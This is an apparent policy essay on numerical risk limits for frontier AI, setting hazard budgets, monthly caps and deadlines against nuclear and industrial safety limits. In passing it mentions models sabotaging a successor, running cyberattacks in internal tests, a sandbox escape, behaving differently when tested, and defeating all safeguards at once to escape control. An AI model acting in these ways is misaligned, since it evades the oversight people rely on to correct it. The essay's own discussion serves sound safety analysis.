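The cumulative hazard, H, connects the first four. A risk cutoff of p\* gives a hazard budget of −ln(1 − p\*), which a regulator can divide by the number of increments, months or companies. The table shows the results for ten increments, 30 months and three companies. The first two rows use Jones's cutoffs for 10 percent growth at γ = 2, the first without halved mortality and the second with it. The last row uses the 40 percent risk that the AI Futures Project thinks a government could achieve.

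| Risk cutoff | Cumulative budget | Per increment | Per month, whole industry | Per month, each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0.050 | 0.50% | 0.17% | 0.06% |
| 29% | 0.34 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.38% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 0.57% |

These conversions hold only at the assumed pace. Jones's planner accepts a 1.67 percent hazard for an increment that raises consumption by 10 percent. At six increments a year, that is 10 percent a year, or about 0.8 percent a month. If developers slow to one increment a year, the same monthly ceiling allows that increment a 10 percent hazard, six times what the planner would accept. If they speed up to twelve, the ceiling allows each increment only half the hazard the planner would accept.

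The 0.8 percent figure is also generous because it assumes that each of the six increments in a year raises consumption by 10 percent, which compounds to 77 percent. If all six together raise it by 10 percent, the ceiling falls to about 0.14 percent a month. The limit for each increment should therefore depend on that increment's benefit. Otherwise a developer can split one model generation into two releases, each with half the hazard and half the benefit, and pass a test that the whole generation would fail.

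Converting a capability threshold into the other forms requires an estimate of the hazard at each capability level. In the takeoff scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer moving at full speed would breach Gan's monthly ceiling about a third of the way through the capability range. A threshold at that point would stop every developer there, including one that had done enough safety research to go much further without breaching the ceiling.

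### The AI Futures Project's monthly cap

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. With three companies, this allows about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a year. The cap roughly matches the project's 40 percent target, because three companies at 1 percent each would reach the corresponding cumulative hazard of 0.51 in 17 months. If the cap slowed the takeoff to 30 months, an average of 1 percent would allow a 59 percent risk. The project intends 1 percent as an average and would set the monthly maximum higher, because the late months are more dangerous.

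For the whole industry, the cap comes to 3 percent a month, almost three times the 1.1 percent that Jones's planner would accept over 30 months even if AI halved mortality, and about 18 times what the planner would accept for growth alone. The project suggests setting the target at the level the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate adequately, then adjusting it as China's behavior becomes clear. It doesn't claim that the benefits justify the cap.

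Under the proposal, several outside organizations would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the company's risk for a specific future period, and the government would compare a weighted average of the estimates with the cap. The method of averaging can matter as much as the cap. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.01, 0.1 and 3 percent, the company fails on the mean of 1.04 percent but passes easily on the median of 0.1 percent. The mean is the right choice for a decision about expected losses if the assessors deserve equal trust.

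Assessors also need to agree on when a takeover has happened. The AI Futures Project suggests early markers, such as the point at which a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. It prefers early markers because a government may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one arrives. But some early events would be recoverable, so the limit on their risk should be looser than the limit on extinction risk. The project would like regulators to set several limits, covering outcomes from lesser catastrophes up to extinction.

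One clear advantage of a cap on risk over a cap on speed is that it rewards anything that makes a system safer. A company could comply by using algorithms that are a tenth as efficient but easier to control, or by withdrawing a model that it caught sabotaging its successor. The drawback is that risk estimates are matters of judgment. Companies will press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes, without anyone being able to prove bias.

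### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both be kept

A regulator that fears a foreign rival will want to limit delay as well as risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests whether the regulator can promise both. Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Under his deadline, no capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months instead of 18.

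The test works backward from the final model:

1. Without any safety research, using the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times.
2. If research is as productive as Gan's fitted value and gets all the computing power, one halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, so both promises fail if research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

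This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that works. The developer spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. It then follows the original full-speed path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for this and the rest for safety research.

Both promises hold under the policy if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that threshold, research removes about 5.8 percent of all later hazard each month. The threshold is above the minimum of 0.57 partly because training the final model adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard one more time. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

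If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial research would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent and also leave a risk of at most 8 percent. Evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore valuable before anyone starts a pause.

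The low risk comes from the policy. The promised ceiling and deadline alone guarantee only that the risk stays below about 77 percent, because a developer that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a cumulative hazard of 1.48. Without the deadline, the ceiling would not guarantee even that, since the risk would reach 95 percent after five years at that level.

A monthly ceiling can also force a developer to pause at the wrong time. In one of Gan's cases, the best 12-month pause starts at month 9.2 and leaves a total risk of 27 percent, but knowledge from that pause fades too much to keep the final models under a ceiling of 0.15 a month. To meet the ceiling, the developer has to wait until at least month 13.5 to start the pause, which raises the total risk to 32 percent. A cumulative budget avoids this problem because it limits total risk directly, although Gan points out that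 the same arithmetic about time applies to it.

### Which outcome each rule leaves uncertain

Gan compares the choice of rule to a problem in Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator wants to reduce pollution but doesn't know how much that will cost firms. With a tax, firms cut pollution until the next cut would cost more than the tax, so the regulator knows the cost of the last cut but not how much pollution will remain. A cap limits pollution to a known amount but leaves the cost uncertain.

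We don't know how much safety research reduces the risk from AI. A risk ceiling fixes the hazard, but the delay it causes depends on how productive that research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that and 52 months at a quarter. If a rule instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, the delay stays the same and the risk varies with research productivity.

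Gan tested each kind of rule on ten versions of the safety technology, with each rule set to cause a year's delay. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowered the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. It can raise the risk because it slows developers mostly near the end.

In Weitzman's analysis, a cap is better than a tax if each extra unit of pollution does much more harm than the last, and a tax is better if each does about the same harm. Small extinction risks are closer to the second case, since a 2 percent hazard is almost exactly twice as bad for a planner as a 1 percent hazard. That favors charging the developer the expected loss. Suppose two increments each carry a 1.2 percent hazard, and one would raise welfare by 0.5 percent and the other by 3 percent. A 1 percent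 cap would block both, while the charge would block only the first, as a planner would, provided the developer receives the whole benefit.

The charge has practical problems, because the developer may not receive the whole benefit or have enough money to pay. It also requires the same hazard estimate as the cap. If a regulator chooses a cap and a deadline, it should decide in advance which one to relax if safety research turns out to be weak. Otherwise companies and officials will make that choice under pressure, when the most dangerous models are nearly ready.

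### Limits in nuclear power and industry

Regulators of older technologies have published numerical limits for decades. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's risk of sudden death from other accidents, an added risk of about one in two million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

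The UK Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, companies must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

The proposed limits for AI are far higher than the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A hazard of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that limit, if each hour a company operates counts as a flight-hour. The AI Futures Project, which makes a similar comparison, acknowledges that its threshold is "enormously high" but doubts that companies could easily meet even that.

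Still, a regulator can't just copy a limit on each person's risk of death. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year wouldn't put anyone's risk above the British limit for the public. But the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and nobody would be left to recover if extinction happened.

The Health and Safety Executive uses a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the allowed frequency kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter than the limit on individual risk. The agency never meant its test for events that large, so neither number is a usable limit for extinction. But the gap between them shows that the limit depends heavily on whether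 a regulator counts each person's risk or the size of the event.

Industrial limits also leave out most of the benefits. At Jones's value of a year of life, an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth accepting for a 0.06 percent rise in consumption. The British public limit is therefore much stricter than the one Jones's planner would set for a technology that made people 10 percent richer. One reason is that a plant's neighbors bear the risk while customers elsewhere get most of the benefit. People who would gain little from AI could object to a limit based on average gains for the same reason.

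### What companies and regulators do in 2026

Current practice relies mostly on capability thresholds and written arguments. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code sets no maximum probability. For each systemic risk, a company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It explains why a given tier is acceptable and allows a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed.

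OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to the risks covered by the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law. It covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses only internally. A limit on step hazard has to apply earlier, before or during training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, partly does this. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold triggered stronger safeguards, but we can't tell from that whether the remaining hazard is 0.1 or 10 percent.

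OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs come closer to a risk limit, since a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and expects that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. A model needs a review before it moves between stages, and the company could naturally apply a limit per increment at these reviews.

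Anthropic publishes its conclusions as ratings in words. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk of harm from models tampering with systems they can access as "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight claims, including that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

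Readers can attach different numbers to such words. If "very unlikely" means 4 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the remaining risk is 1.6 percent, just within the planner's limit of 1.67 percent. If they mean 8 and 50 percent, the remaining risk is 4 percent, more than twice the limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10 percent, which is too coarse for limits of this size.

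Outside reviewers have found the conclusions more convincing than the arguments for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities support a low risk estimate for the models that existed in July but give little reassurance about stronger ones. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

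Capability thresholds are also hard to check. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects self-improving AI to become a concern once AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the company concluded that this had not yet happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

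METR had much more access for that work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. The public version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

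Access is improving. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations, including METR, would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of single models at release. Periodic company-wide assessments suit a monthly ceiling or a cumulative budget because they can cover both state hazard from models already in use and step hazard from models in training.

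### Whether anyone can measure hazards this small

No method in use today can show that a frontier developer's hazard is below 0.8 percent a month. To be 95 percent confident of that from direct observation alone, assessors would need about 30 years without a catastrophe, with the hazard constant throughout. For a limit of 1.67 percent per increment, they would need about 180 increments without one.

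Nuclear engineers also estimate the chance of a meltdown by measuring how often pumps, valves and operators fail and combining the rates. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Analysts add allowances for shared causes, such as a flood that disables both pumps.

Shared causes are a much larger problem for AI. Suppose three safeguards each miss a tenth of dangerous models. If their failures were independent, all three would miss only one dangerous model in a thousand. But if one dangerous model in twenty is capable enough to evade all three, the combined miss rate is at least fifty times as high. Unlike a pump, a model whose goal is to escape control has a reason to defeat every safeguard at once.

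Behavioral tests face a similar limit. About 300 tests without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of such situations. The result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations in its report that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow.

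Assessors can still give a range, and a regulator can set the limit to allow for it. Suppose their middle estimate is 0.8 percent a month, but the true hazard is equally likely to be a tenth of that, exactly that or ten times that. The average hazard is then about 3 percent a month. To keep the average at or below 0.8 percent, the regulator would have to require a middle estimate no higher than about 0.2 percent.

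It could also regulate something inspectors can observe, such as how companies use computing power. The AI Futures Project recommends starting there and moving to a cap on risk once competent assessors exist. It suggests, for example, that companies spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving that research to its competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to judge every project. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a risk cap, but it leaves the level of risk unknown.

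### Testing a limit before adopting it

Because the inputs are so uncertain, a planner should find out which of them could change the decision. For a small increment, the largest acceptable step hazard is

g/v(c) + (Δm − Δh)/(ρ + h)

Here g is the proportional rise in consumption, Δm is the fall in the yearly death rate, and Δh is the rise in the yearly extinction hazard. As in Jones's model, the formula gives full weight to the additional people alive because of lower mortality. If the increment could also cause smaller disasters, the planner should subtract the expected loss from them, d.

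The table gives an example in which each increment raises consumption by 10 percent and the state hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year. The last two columns show how many of ten increments pass if their step hazards add up to a 10 percent risk, either spread evenly or rising as in Gan's scenario. For simplicity, the same limit applies to all ten.

| Assumptions | Largest acceptable step hazard | Increments that pass, even hazard | Increments that pass, rising hazard |
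|---|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption, no lasting effects | 1.67% | 10 | 8 |
| People twice as rich, γ = 1 | 1.49% | 10 | 7 |
| People twice as rich, γ = 2 | 0.77% | 0 | 4 |
| Extinction hazard rises by 0.01 points a year, ρ = 3% | 1.34% | 10 | 7 |
| The same, ρ = 1% | 0.76% | 0 | 4 |
| The same, ρ = 0.1% | Below zero | 0 | 0 |
| Death rate falls by 0.01 points a year, ρ = 1% | 2.58% | 10 | 10 |
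| The same, but cures would arrive 20 years later anyway | 1.85% | 10 | 8 |

A planner using the table for a real decision would replace these values with its own estimates and add combinations, such as a high γ with large gains in health. If the number of increments that pass hardly changes, the planner can adopt the limit with some confidence. If the number jumps between zero and ten, as in the column for even hazard, the limit depends mostly on one disputed input, and the planner should identify that input.

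Some faults in a risk limit are visible without calculation. A limit is badly specified if it applies to each company but nobody has added up the total risk across companies, or if it has no end date and so allows any amount of risk in the long run. It is too rigid if it stays the same as people get richer. A limit that covers only some developers can make things worse, as Gan found for a ceiling that applies only in the leading country.

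Another warning sign is a limit that moves whenever a model approaches it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its safety rules outdated in August and began rewriting them after the sandbox escape. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons in its August report. Such revisions can be improvements, and OpenAI tightened its controls while it rewrote the rules. Outsiders can tell an improvement from an excuse only if they can compare the old and new limits and know whether the company had already tested the next model when it made the change.
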